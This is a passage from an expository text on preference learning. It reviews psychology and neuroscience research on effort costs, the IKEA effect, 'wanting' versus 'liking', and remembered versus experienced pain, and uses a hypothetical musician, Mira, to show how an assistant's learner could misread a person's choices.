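The evidence is mixed. *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes* (Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski, 2017) tested seven formulas on data from 114 people. Among the formulas with one free parameter, an exponential curve fitted best. Like the hyperbola, it falls most steeply at the start. When a second parameter was allowed, a power function fitted best for both physical and mental effort.

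Mental effort may follow a different cost curve from physical effort, even in the same person. Chong, Apps and colleagues (2017), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs*, offered 34 people the same rewards for two kinds of work. The mental task was to watch streams of characters and switch attention between them up to six times, and the physical task was to hold a grip at up to a third of maximum force. On average, participants accepted the two tasks equally often. When the researchers fitted each person separately, a hyperbolic cost best described the mental task and a parabolic cost best described the physical one. The correlation between people's sensitivities to the two kinds of effort was only 0.22, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. Mira's reluctance to climb stairs would therefore be a poor guide to her reluctance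 to fill in forms. Effort costs also differ between mental tasks. Participants in *Domain-general cognitive motivation* discounted rewards more for understanding speech through heavy noise than for a hard N-back.

These shapes depend partly on how researchers number the levels of effort. Six switches of attention may not take twice the effort of three, and if the first switch is by far the hardest, a person who minds every unit of felt effort equally will still produce a curve that falls steeply at the start. Unlike force and energy, mental effort has no agreed unit, and *Wagers for work* notes that nobody yet knows which parts of working memory and mental control people most dislike using.

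If the effort cost of cycling were parabolic, the odds of Mira going to rehearsal would fall slowly with distance for nearby halls and quickly for distant ones. A learner that fitted a linear cost to her trips to nearby halls would then overestimate how far she was willing to ride.

### What else the price includes

Any difference between the easy and hard tasks besides effort, such as time, also affects the price. In Treadway and colleagues' experiment, a hard trial lasted about 30 seconds and an easy one about 15, and the session ended after 20 minutes. A participant who thought in terms of pay per minute would have taken the easy task whenever the hard one offered less than $2, even if she didn't mind pressing buttons. The researchers built in this trade-off so that always choosing one task would not be the best strategy, but it means the choices do not measure effort alone. Klein-Flügge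 and colleagues avoided the problem by making every squeeze last 12 seconds and having participants who chose the effortless option wait just as long.

People may also refuse a hard task because they expect to fail and go unpaid. Chong and colleagues trained participants until they earned rewards on more than 80 per cent of trials, and found that a person's success at each level did not predict her choices after allowing for effort and reward. Westbrook and colleagues told participants that payment depended on keeping up their effort, whatever their score, and found that harder versions of the task still lost value after adjusting for accuracy and speed. It may be impossible to separate effort completely from the risk of failure, because the likelihood of mistakes seems to be part of what people mean by effort. *More Effort, Less Fatigue* cites evidence that people regard short tasks with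 many errors as more effortful than longer, easier tasks.

Ability also complicates the measurement of effort costs. Setting each task as a fraction of a person's strength makes it about equally hard for everyone, which suits a psychologist studying motivation but removes a difference that an assistant needs to know about. In such an experiment, Tom would be given a shorter ride than Mira because of his bad knee, and the two might turn out to be equally sensitive to effort. To predict whether he will cycle to a particular hall, a learner would need to combine that sensitivity with a measure of what his knee can manage. Ability can also make people look fond of effort. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, some participants occasionally chose the harder of two tasks, and did so more as the reward rose. The extent to which the harder task slowed them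 down predicted this response to reward.

People find effort less worthwhile as they tire during a session. Treadway and colleagues found that the odds of choosing the harder task fell by roughly a quarter over 50 trials, and they adjusted for this decline. Klein-Flügge and colleagues, whose participants squeezed less often, found no decline. Some people are already tired when they arrive. *Heightened effort discounting is a common feature of both apathy and fatigue* links both apathy and fatigue to a steeper loss of value as effort increases, so a steep curve doesn't show whether someone is fatigued or apathetic.

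Boredom can bias the estimate the other way. A player who refused a challenge in Mehrhof and Nord's game received one point and waited for as long as the challenge would have taken. Both options therefore took the same time, but anyone who hated waiting had an extra reason to accept, which makes effort seem less unpleasant than it is. Players accepted 77 per cent of challenges. Mehrhof and Nord's model had separate parameters for sensitivity to effort, sensitivity to reward and general readiness to accept any challenge. Players with more symptoms of anhedonia or apathy were less ready to accept, but their symptoms did not predict their sensitivity to effort or reward. This weakens the natural reading of Treadway and colleagues' result, since people who turn down hard work may not find it more unpleasant than others do.

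The price also depends on what a person gives up by working. *When do we experience effort?* gives the example of someone who reads a difficult book for a book club when she could be watching television. The book has a utility of 10 and television a utility of 5, and reading feels like hard work. Half an hour later, she is enjoying the book so much that its utility has risen to 15. She still gives up 5 by not watching television, but reading no longer feels like an effort. The feeling therefore can't depend only on the value of the forgone alternative, although that value does affect choices. A laboratory price reflects a comparison with an easier task or an idle wait, while Mira at home compares playing her cello with scrolling through a feed designed to be hard to put down.

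### How stable a person's price is

An assistant could use these measurements only if a person's scores were stable over time. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) tested 72 healthy volunteers twice, four weeks apart. They report intraclass correlations, which give the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. In one set of tasks, participants rated and chose among descriptions of everyday efforts, rewards and punishments, such as walking up five flights of stairs or filling in a form. The correlations were 0.53 for effort and 0.69 for reward. In another set, participants squeezed a handle for sums between 1 cent and €20, and the correlations were 0.41 for the cost of effort and 0.28 for the effect of fatigue. The group's average effort costs hardly changed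 between visits, so the instability was in individual scores.

Other retests give similar results. When Mehrhof and Nord tested 30 people a week apart, every parameter had an intraclass correlation above 0.4, and a person's own estimates predicted her choices in the other session better than the group's averages did. In *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, correlations for effort discounting between pairs of sessions ranged from 0.43 to 0.73. Some of the change between sessions is probably real. *Day-to-day fluctuations in motivation drive effort-based decision-making* had people play eight games over 15 days, and attributes differences in their choices to how motivated they were at the time.

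Because a single measurement has a reliability of only 0.41, a learner should give it limited weight. If Mira's measured effort cost is twice the average, and measurement error is unrelated to the true cost, the best estimate is about 1.4 times the average. Even that estimate may apply only to the task that produced it. Jaffré and colleagues found no significant correlation between effort costs in the everyday choices and in the grip task. They also note that their choice model does not determine the overall scale of a person's values, just as the attendance record determined only the ratio V/κ.

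### Work that people want to do

In all three paradigms the harder task pays more, so a participant who enjoys the work makes the same choices as one who wants the money. Westbrook and colleagues' procedure could not have recorded this enjoyment, because the sum offered for the 1-back never rose above $2. For someone who preferred the 4-back at equal pay, it would have measured an effort cost of about zero, even though her true cost was negative. Some participants chose the harder version every time.

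People usually avoid effort but sometimes prefer it, which Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) called "the effort paradox". Several explanations are possible, and each has different consequences for an assistant.

People may value the effort itself. Someone doing a crossword has no use for the completed grid, and *More Effort, Less Fatigue* points out that such puzzles usually bring no external reward. The satisfaction comes from solving them, including the feeling of being good at it. Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness explains how a taste for effort could develop. If hard work repeatedly leads to reward, the sensation of working hard becomes somewhat rewarding too, and the person becomes more willing to work hard at other things. On this theory, k depends partly on a person's history, and an assistant that removes all effort also removes experiences that might have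 led the person to mind effort less.

Effort may instead change how people value its result. Aronson and Mills, in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), tested this with women students who had volunteered for a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words aloud to the experimenter, and others read milder ones. They then listened to a deliberately dull recording of the group. Those who had the more embarrassing initiation rated the group more highly. Aronson and Mills explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. People dislike thinking that they suffered for something worthless, and they can avoid the thought by deciding that it was good.

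The embarrassing initiation might have had its effect in another way, for instance by making the recording a relief. *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) describes a replication meant to exclude such explanations. Participants received electric shocks, which some took as an initiation and others as part of an unrelated procedure. Stronger shocks increased liking only among those who took them as an initiation. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the original experiment with 70 participants and gave about half of them a reward for completing the initiation, which should reduce dissonance by giving them another reason for having gone through it. The effect of severity depended on whether participants had received the reward.

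A large replication across many laboratories recently failed to reproduce one of dissonance theory's main findings, though that experiment had people write essays against their own opinions and did not involve initiations. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), who took part in the replication, say in *When replication fails* that the failure does not disprove the theory. The result on initiations could also be explained without dissonance, since a student who notices how much she put up with might conclude that she must have wanted to join.

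The IKEA effect, named after the company whose furniture customers assemble themselves, is the extra value people place on things they have made through ordinary work, with no humiliation involved. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA effect*, had people assemble storage boxes, fold origami and build Lego sets. The builders valued their amateurish creations about as highly as those of experts, and expected other people to agree. The extra value disappeared when they took their creations apart or failed to finish them, so labour alone was not enough. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) found the effect again and traced it to psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own. Experiments with children also suggest that having made the thing matters more than the amount of effort, because children who worked harder on their creations did not value them more.

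The effect of effort on a reward's value also seems to depend on who benefits. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports that effort to benefit oneself increased the reward's value afterwards, while effort to benefit someone else reduced it before, during and after the work.

None of these experiments shows that effort makes the result better to live with. Aronson and Mills collected their ratings after the recording ended, so they measured remembered value. Studies of the IKEA effect mostly measure what people would pay, which is a form of decision utility. Someone may pay more for a shelf because she built it, yet get no more pleasure from it over the following year.

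Effort can also be evidence of a goal's value without adding to it. The infants' inference from the circle's jumps, for example, doesn't require jumping to make the target better. People also infer effort from value. *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effort* questions the usual assumption that people judge a goal's value and cost separately, since they also expect better goals to be harder to reach. If Mira assumes that a prestigious orchestra must rehearse very hard, her estimate of the effort depends partly on how good she thinks the orchestra is.

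### What a fixed penalty removes

Most models of effort treat it only as a cost. Suppose Mira needs a cello arrangement of a folk tune to play at her sister's wedding. A competent arrangement is worth 6 to her, whoever writes it. Each hour she works on it adds 3 because it makes the arrangement more her own, while her effort cost is 0.5 times the square of the hours, as in the parabolic formula. The learner uses the same effort cost but leaves out the added value.

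| Hours of her own work | Worth to Mira | Worth according to the learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | −2 |

The best plan for Mira is to work for three hours. An assistant that maximises the learner's estimate will write the whole arrangement for her, and she will end up with 6 instead of 10.5.

Watching her work would make the error worse. If she has spent three hours on each earlier arrangement, a learner that treats effort purely as a cost will infer that she wants finished arrangements very badly, since only a large reward could justify so much work. That inference will make it even more likely to supply them. The naive utility calculus starts from the same assumption and leads to the same mistake.

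Even with a second term, the learner may be unable to separate the cost of effort from the worth it adds. If both grew in proportion to the hours, at rates k and a, the total would be R + (a − k)E, and choices between different amounts of work would reveal only the difference between the two rates. A laboratory measurement of k might not help, because effort costs carry over poorly from one task to another. The learner needs cases where the work stays the same but its contribution to the result changes. Norton and colleagues created one by having people take their creations apart. A gentler version would be to see what Mira would charge for three hours of similar work on an arrangement for a stranger, although she might also care less about helping a stranger.

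She may also value some hours of work more than others. Choosing the harmonies makes the piece hers, while copying out a clean score probably adds nothing, and she would be glad to hand that over. Because the IKEA effect disappeared when people failed to finish, an assistant that helped her past a bar she was stuck on could increase the value she places on all the work she had already done. A penalty that is the same for every hour cannot distinguish these kinds of help from writing the piece for her.

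## Wanting something without liking it

The methods described so far treat the effort someone accepts as a sign of how satisfying she expects the result to be. Since the 1990s, the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that motivation can be separate from pleasure. An animal may work hard for something because its brain has made the thing attractive, even if having it brings little enjoyment. They call this motivational pull "wanting", or incentive salience, and the pleasure reaction to the reward itself "liking". The quotation marks distinguish these technical terms from the everyday words and from people's own reports of what they want and like.

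Cues often trigger "wanting", as when the smell of food suddenly makes someone hungry. Berridge and Aldridge treat "wanting" as a form of decision utility. Berridge (2023) argues that people and animals can desire outcomes they remember as bad and predict will be bad again, so "wanting" differs from anticipated satisfaction.

Suppose Mira's phone buzzes while she is deciding whether to practise, and the sound adds 2 to the feed's decision utility without changing how much she expects to enjoy scrolling. The gap between the feed and the cello grows from 1 to 3. With β at 1, the probability that she scrolls rises from 0.73 to 0.95. A learner whose data omits the buzz will infer that she values the feed more, or that β has tripled.

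### Lever presses and tongue movements

Researchers measure "wanting" in rats by how quickly the rats approach a reward or its cue, how much they consume and how hard they will work. To measure "liking", researchers film the rats' facial reactions to a taste and score them in slow motion. Rats stick out their tongues sideways and lick their paws when they receive sugar solution, but gape and shake their heads when they receive something disgusting.

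The two measures respond differently to drugs. The main evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists once thought produced pleasure. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed earlier work and added a new study of dopamine depletion. They proposed that dopamine supplies incentive salience, and concluded that it supplies neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning about it. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder for it, and blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. Neither change reliably alters their facial reactions.

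Opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, do alter those reactions. *Advances in the neurobiological bases for food 'liking' versus 'wanting'* (Castro and Berridge, 2014) describes "hedonic hotspots", small areas of the brain where chemical stimulation increases positive reactions to pleasant tastes. Opioids also increase motivation in areas outside the hotspots, so liking and wanting don't depend on entirely separate chemicals.

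A count of lever presses, like the record of Mira's cycling, reflects only the balance between attraction and effort, so a drug might raise the count just by making pressing less tiring. Approach to a cue is better evidence of attraction when it takes little effort and brings no reward.

### The lever that meant salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013; Mike Robinson, not Terry), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used such a cue to test whether "wanting" has to come from past rewards. They taught 12 rats that when a metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, a tube would squirt water about three times as salty as the sea into their mouths. A second lever with a different sound predicted sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against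 the opposite wall.

The researchers paired each lever with its taste at least 50 times, then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the animals had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever appeared, the rats immediately approached, sniffed and gnawed it, although the salt had always tasted disgusting to them. They pressed it over ten times more than on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

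The result separates "wanting" from remembered value, because the rats had only bad memories of the salt. On its own, it does not separate "wanting" from "liking", because "liking" rose as well. More than 80 per cent of the rats made positive facial reactions towards the end of the lever's appearance. When the salt came back later that day, the rats made 40 times as many positive reactions to it as before.

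To describe the change, Robinson and Berridge use an equation that adjusts a cue's learned value to the state of the body:

V(cue) = (r + log κ) + γV(next state)

Here r is what the animal has learned about the cue, γ discounts later events and κ represents the animal's present state. When the animal is in the same state as when it learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2 and hunger for salt raises log κ to 5, the first term becomes 3 and the lever becomes attractive without any new learning. Multiplying r by κ would not work, because κ is positive and the product would still be negative. κ also has to be specific to salt, since the sugar lever became no more attractive. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* applies the same approach to amphetamine, which raises dopamine and changes how attractive a cue for sugar is.

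Other experiments limit how far this result generalizes. In them, rats newly short of sodium did not take actions that used to produce salt until they had tasted it again. Robinson and Berridge think their own rats changed at once because they had a distinctive cue in front of them, whereas the other rats had to rely on memories of how good the outcome had been.

The role of dopamine in salt appetite is also uncertain. In another 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recently active neurons, and found that the lever and the sodium shortage together greatly increased activity in reward circuits, including an area that contains dopamine neurons. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of those circuits, did not change salt appetite, although shutting down the whole nucleus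 accumbens weakened the motivation for salt. The behavioural finding doesn't depend on which chemical is responsible.

The experiment implies that a preference learner can predict the opposite of what an animal does next, even from a long and perfectly consistent record of choices. More data from the first bodily state would only have made the wrong prediction more confident. To predict correctly, the learner would need to represent the animal's bodily state and the lever's association with salt.

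### Addiction and drug studies in people

Addiction is the main human example of "wanting" without "liking". Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addictive drugs make some people's dopamine systems lastingly oversensitive, so that drugs and their cues become more attractive without becoming more pleasant. They restate the theory in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on* (2024). *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes the craving as persisting long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure, even though the user recognises the harm. Some people who take dopamine medication for Parkinson's disease develop similar compulsive behaviour.

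Differences between the brain systems for wanting and liking might explain why wanting without liking is more common than the reverse. *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) describes the systems behind "wanting" as large and robust, and those behind "liking" as smaller and more fragile.

Addiction alone doesn't show that people can want something without liking it, because they may also take a drug from habit or to relieve withdrawal. A more direct test is to give people a drug that affects dopamine, then measure both how hard they will work for a reward and how much they enjoy it. Reviews of such evidence mostly agree with the animal findings. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that raising dopamine with amphetamine increases motivation in both people and rats, and that manipulating dopamine does not reliably change pleasure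 in either. *On the physiology of jouissance* cites evidence that raising dopamine is not enough to make people feel pleasure. However, amphetamine also affects other brain chemicals and might make work feel easier, so greater willingness to work is only indirect evidence of stronger "wanting".

### Dayan's account: pleasure as an early estimate

If "wanting" drives behaviour, it isn't obvious why animals also have "liking". *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) offers an explanation from reinforcement learning. Food matters to an animal because of its nutrition, which the gut takes a long time to assess. By then the animal has done many other things, so it is hard to work out which action led to the nutrition. A sweet taste provides an immediate guess about the nutrition to come. On this account, "liking" is that guess, and "wanting" is determined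 by the slower signal from the gut, which reaches the dopamine system through the vagus nerve.

The model starts from a standard way of learning a value function, whose current estimate is V. At each step the learner computes a prediction error δ, the difference between what it expected and what it now has reason to expect:

δ = r + V(next state) − V(state)

It then adds a fraction α of this error, δ, to V(state). If things turn out better than expected, δ is positive and the estimate goes up. Many neuroscientists believe that brief bursts of activity in some dopamine neurons signal δ.

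In Dayan's first simulation, an animal finds food on 30 per cent of trials. When it does, a digestive reward of 1 arrives at the tenth step, so the correct estimate for the starting state is 0.3. The animal begins with every estimate at 0 and α at 0.1. The first meal changes only the estimate next to the digestive reward, the second begins to change the one before that, and so on back to the start. The starting estimate doesn't move until the animal has found food about ten times, which takes more than 30 trials on average, and then it barely moves.

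Dayan speeds this up with potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It adds a second term to the prediction error:

δ = r + [φ(next state) − φ(state)] + V(next state) − V(state)

The function φ, called a potential, is a guess at the reward still to come. Here it is 0 at the start, rises to 1 when the animal tastes the food, stays there during digestion and returns to 0 when the nutrition registers. The first taste produces a prediction error of 1, and the starting estimate rises to 0.1 immediately. When the digestive reward arrives, φ falls by 1, and the two cancel. In Dayan's terms, the pleasure of the taste comes from the rise in φ.

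The bracketed term is a difference because simply adding extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In a well-known case, a learner riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles. With a potential, the learner loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so circling earns nothing. Shaping then changes only the speed of learning, not the final estimates of long-run reward. Dayan compares "liking" to a loan that later nutrition has to repay.

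The guess need not be perfect. In another simulation, φ fades steadily after the taste, and the nutrition arrives over five steps. The starting estimate rises quickly, dips as the fading produces negative errors, and then recovers. V eventually makes up for whatever φ gets wrong, so their sum equals the true long-run reward.

Dayan then separates sweetness from nutrition. Each of three flavours appears reliably, and α is 0.4. In the table, φ is the potential after tasting, and the equation gives the value after one taste.

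| Flavour | φ | Digestive reward | Learned value after one taste | Final learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sweet, no nutrition | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fairly sweet, fairly nutritious | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The order of the flavours reverses completely over time. The sweet flavour becomes attractive at once, but φ later drops from 2 to 0 with no reward to offset it, and the resulting negative errors gradually spread back to the start. The nutritious flavour gains value slowly because nothing in its taste predicts the benefit. A learner that recorded the animal's choices after a single taste would therefore rank the flavours in the opposite order from one that recorded them much later. Dayan knew of no experiment with these three flavours, so the curves are predictions.

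Related experiments support the general idea. Some separate taste from nutrition by letting an animal lick one substance while a tube delivers another into its stomach. They suggest that the effects in the gut determine how much animals go on to eat more than the taste does. Dayan also cites a finding that sugar and the calorie-free sweetener sucralose release the same amount of dopamine in one part of the reward system. That fits a model in which sweetness feeds into the prediction error before signals from the gut arrive.

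### Whether pleasure or long-run worth should count

For Kahneman and colleagues, an observer can tell from experienced utility that the amnesic patient's toasters are not equally good for him. Berridge and Aldridge likewise hold that a good hedonic decision means choosing whatever the person will like most. On both views "wanting" is less trustworthy, because it can drive people towards things that give them no pleasure. Dayan argues the reverse. He treats pleasure as provisional and holds that the delayed assessment behind "wanting" tracks long-run worth and ought to determine the choice when the two disagree.

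His view explains why people shouldn't always trust pleasure. An animal that chose food only by its sweetness would starve on sucralose. The view also explains why "liking" and "wanting" usually agree, since a guess that was often wrong would not help anyone learn.

But the delayed assessment is sometimes wrong too. Fructose tastes sweeter than glucose and helps build fat stores, yet Dayan notes that it apparently produces little "wanting" signal from the gut. When animals eat nutritious and empty pellets less than two minutes apart, they often credit the wrong one. In addiction, a drug that acts directly on the dopamine system may increase "wanting" without any long-run benefit. Dayan mentions addiction but doesn't simulate it.

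The salt experiment is hard to explain with the simple version of his model, because the lever became attractive before the rats had any experience of salt in their new state. Berridge takes such results as evidence that desire is a different process from predicting gain. A reinforcement learner can reproduce some of them if its rewards depend on the body's needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state, and Dayan discusses similar models. In *Liking*, a short guide they wrote together, Berridge and Dayan (2021) agree that "liking" and "wanting" are closely related but sometimes diverge. They disagree about what each is for.

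Pleasure could matter as more than a forecast even if Dayan is right about its purpose. For Dayan, long-run worth is nutrition, or more generally whatever helped an animal's ancestors survive. A person may care about a good meal because she will feel well tomorrow, in which case signals from her gut are evidence about her later experience. She may also enjoy a dessert that does nothing for her survival and be right to count the enjoyment as a benefit. An assistant that followed Dayan's "wanting" would treat that enjoyment as an error to correct. One that maximised momentary "liking" would keep serving her sucralose for its sweetness, even though it doesn't nourish her.

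Some researchers reject the division between wanting and liking that this argument depends on. Edmund Rolls argues in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* that a single specification of a reward explains both why an animal works for it and why receiving it feels good. He argues that this is economical because genes need to specify each goal only once. He calls the dissociation "apparent" and treats "wanting" as conditioned approach to cues. Shenhav, in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, proposes that feeling is the only form of value that drives action. If so, a person who pursues something they don't enjoy must still be responding to some feeling, perhaps relief or the pleasure of pursuing it.

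### Faces and ratings

The animal evidence depends on whether tongue movements indicate pleasure. The salt experiment supports this, because the same liquid drew gapes on one day and tongue protrusions on another, so these reactions are not a fixed reflex to a chemical. The rats also reacted positively to the lever when they had no salt in their mouths. But these reactions might show only that a rat is ready to swallow a liquid or spit it out, which would be useful whether or not it felt anything. Even if they do reflect a pleasure process in the brain, that process may not be conscious, so "liking" is not simply another name for experienced value. *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness* (Anselme and Robinson, 2015) examines this question.

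People's reports of their experience may not distinguish the two terms. *The Neural Correlates of Desire* describes an experiment in which participants classified pictures by how desirable they found the contents. Someone with a full stomach might call cake undesirable although she likes cake, and a heterosexual man might call a favourite actor undesirable. The same paper cites a study of chocolate in which ratings of pleasantness correlated with activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while ratings of "wanting" did not. So people can answer the two questions differently. It is less clear whether ratings of wanting measure incentive salience, because someone who says how much she wants a thing may be reporting the pleasure she expects or a considered goal. For example, Mira could truthfully say that she wants to practise while reaching for her phone.

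### Estimating "wanting" from three million players

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly had to work with behaviour alone. In an early large-scale study, *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience*, Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues (2021) analysed 3.2 million people playing six video games published by Square Enix. For each session, they recorded how long the player had been away, how long the session lasted, how much of it was active play and how many actions the player took.

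Bonometti and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one session to the next, to predict the same figures for the following session and how many sessions remained. All the predictions had to pass through one shared layer. Incentive salience should affect how often, how long and how intensely someone plays, so they reasoned that this layer would come to approximate it.

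The network's average error was 33 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for assuming that the next session would repeat the last. On this measure, a forecast that is half or twice the true figure has an error of 33 per cent. The network was worst at predicting how long players would stay away, with an error of 54 per cent. Its shared layer separated the six games and, within each game, arranged players by how intensely they were likely to play in future.

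A measure of incentive salience should have those properties, but other measures would have them too. Bonometti and colleagues acknowledge that many different internal states could have produced the same behaviour and that the layer is not guaranteed to match "wanting". They could not tell whether a change in play came from the player, the game or the rest of the player's life. In one game, a group with long, intense sessions had fewer sessions ahead of them than a group with short ones. The researchers suggest that the intense players may have used up most of the game's content, in which case the lower number would be weak evidence about their motivation.

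Bonometti and colleagues also had no independent measure of reward. They inferred it from how much people played, assuming that people repeat what rewards them, and left out "liking" because it is hard to measure outside a laboratory. Newer networks could presumably forecast play more accurately, but the data would still not show whether people liked playing. Operators of feeds that people overuse have the same kind of data, with the same omission. Bonometti and colleagues suggest testing their method on laboratory data, where an experimenter controls the rewards. To find out whether the players who kept coming back enjoyed the game, researchers would also have to record how it felt while they played.

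## Experience as it is lived and as it is remembered

The most direct way to find out how something feels is to ask people repeatedly while it is happening. In the early 1990s, Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators did this with people who were watching films, holding a hand in cold water or undergoing medical procedures, and afterwards asked them how the whole episode had been. The later answers differed systematically from the ones given during the episode, and when people had to choose which episode to repeat, most chose based on their memories.

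### Two rules for scoring an episode

Suppose one patient rates her pain every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10 and gives 2, 5 and 8, while another gives 2, 5, 8 and 4. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's theory of experienced utility adds up the moments, which makes the longer episode worse. Under the underlying principle, which Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call temporal monotonicity, extra moments of misery should make an experience worse and extra moments of pleasure should make it better. The peak-end rule instead scores an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its last one.

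| Rule | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over time | 15 | 19 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |
| Average of all moments | 5 | 4.75 |

People's judgements follow the peak-end rule here. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier experiment in which participants saw series of this kind, which they believed were another person's discomfort ratings during experiences such as loud drilling. They judged the longer series much less unpleasant than the shorter one. Across all the series, peak and end together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in judgements, and duration added only 3 per cent.

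The plain average in the bottom row of the table also favours the longer episode, because the final 4 is below the average of the other three. Every kind of averaging ignores duration, so evidence that people neglect duration does not show that they rely on the peak and the end.

### Ninety seconds of cold water

Kahneman and Fredrickson's group then tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. Their participants were 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, but he kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most people still find painful. The researchers varied the order of the trials and which hand went with which. Throughout both trials, the student turned a dial to show his discomfort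 on a scale from 0 to 14.

At the 60-second mark, average discomfort was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. It fell by 2.7 points during the long trial's extra half-minute. The researchers then told the students they would have a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long one, even though the short one would have meant less pain. Among the 21 students whose discomfort had dropped by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 had felt little or no relief and split almost evenly, as the peak-end rule predicts.

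Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but gave that fact little weight. Their choices correlated at 0.80 with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable, and at 0.16 with which trial they thought was longer. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any of them would have kept his hand in the water after 60 seconds if someone had offered him a towel. They conclude that the students made a mistake by trusting their memories, rather than deliberately accepting some pain in exchange for a pleasant memory.

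The amnesic patient with two toasters could not learn from his shocks because he forgot them. These students had ordinary memories and had felt both options within about the past half-hour, yet their choices ranked the two experiences in the wrong order. A reward function fitted to those choices would assign a positive reward to an extra 30 seconds of cold water.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

The same pattern appears in hospitals, where the pain is greater and the memory of it has consequences. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients reported their pain during the procedure and rated the total pain afterwards. Those ratings correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain of the last three minutes. Patients did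 not remember long procedures as especially bad, although the colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. According to an early account by Kahneman and colleagues, the doctors and nurses in the room made the same error when they estimated a patient's overall discomfort.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 outpatients to test whether a gentler ending causes a better memory. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which is uncomfortable but hurts less than what comes before. Staff opened the envelope with each patient's assignment only at the last stage of the procedure, so they could not treat the groups differently until then.

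| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The change improved how patients remembered the examination by about a tenth. Its effect on whether they returned is less certain. Over a median of 5.3 years, the difference in return rates was small enough to be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings.

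The trial also does not show that patients preferred more pain in total. Average pain multiplied by duration was about 99 for the usual ending and 97 for the extended one, so any discomfort the extra minutes added was too small to appear in the totals. Remembered discomfort was more closely related to average pain than the peak-end rule suggests, with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for peak pain and 0.33 for final pain. The correlation with duration was only 0.10. Most patients had received sedatives or painkillers, which might have blurred their memories, but the correlation with duration was no stronger among those who had received none.

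### What later studies found

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). Peak and end predicted evaluations better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the overall trend. The effect of duration was essentially zero. However, the average predicted evaluations about as well as peak and end did. The peak, end and average are correlated in most experiences, so a high correlation between one of them and later evaluations doesn't show which one people use.

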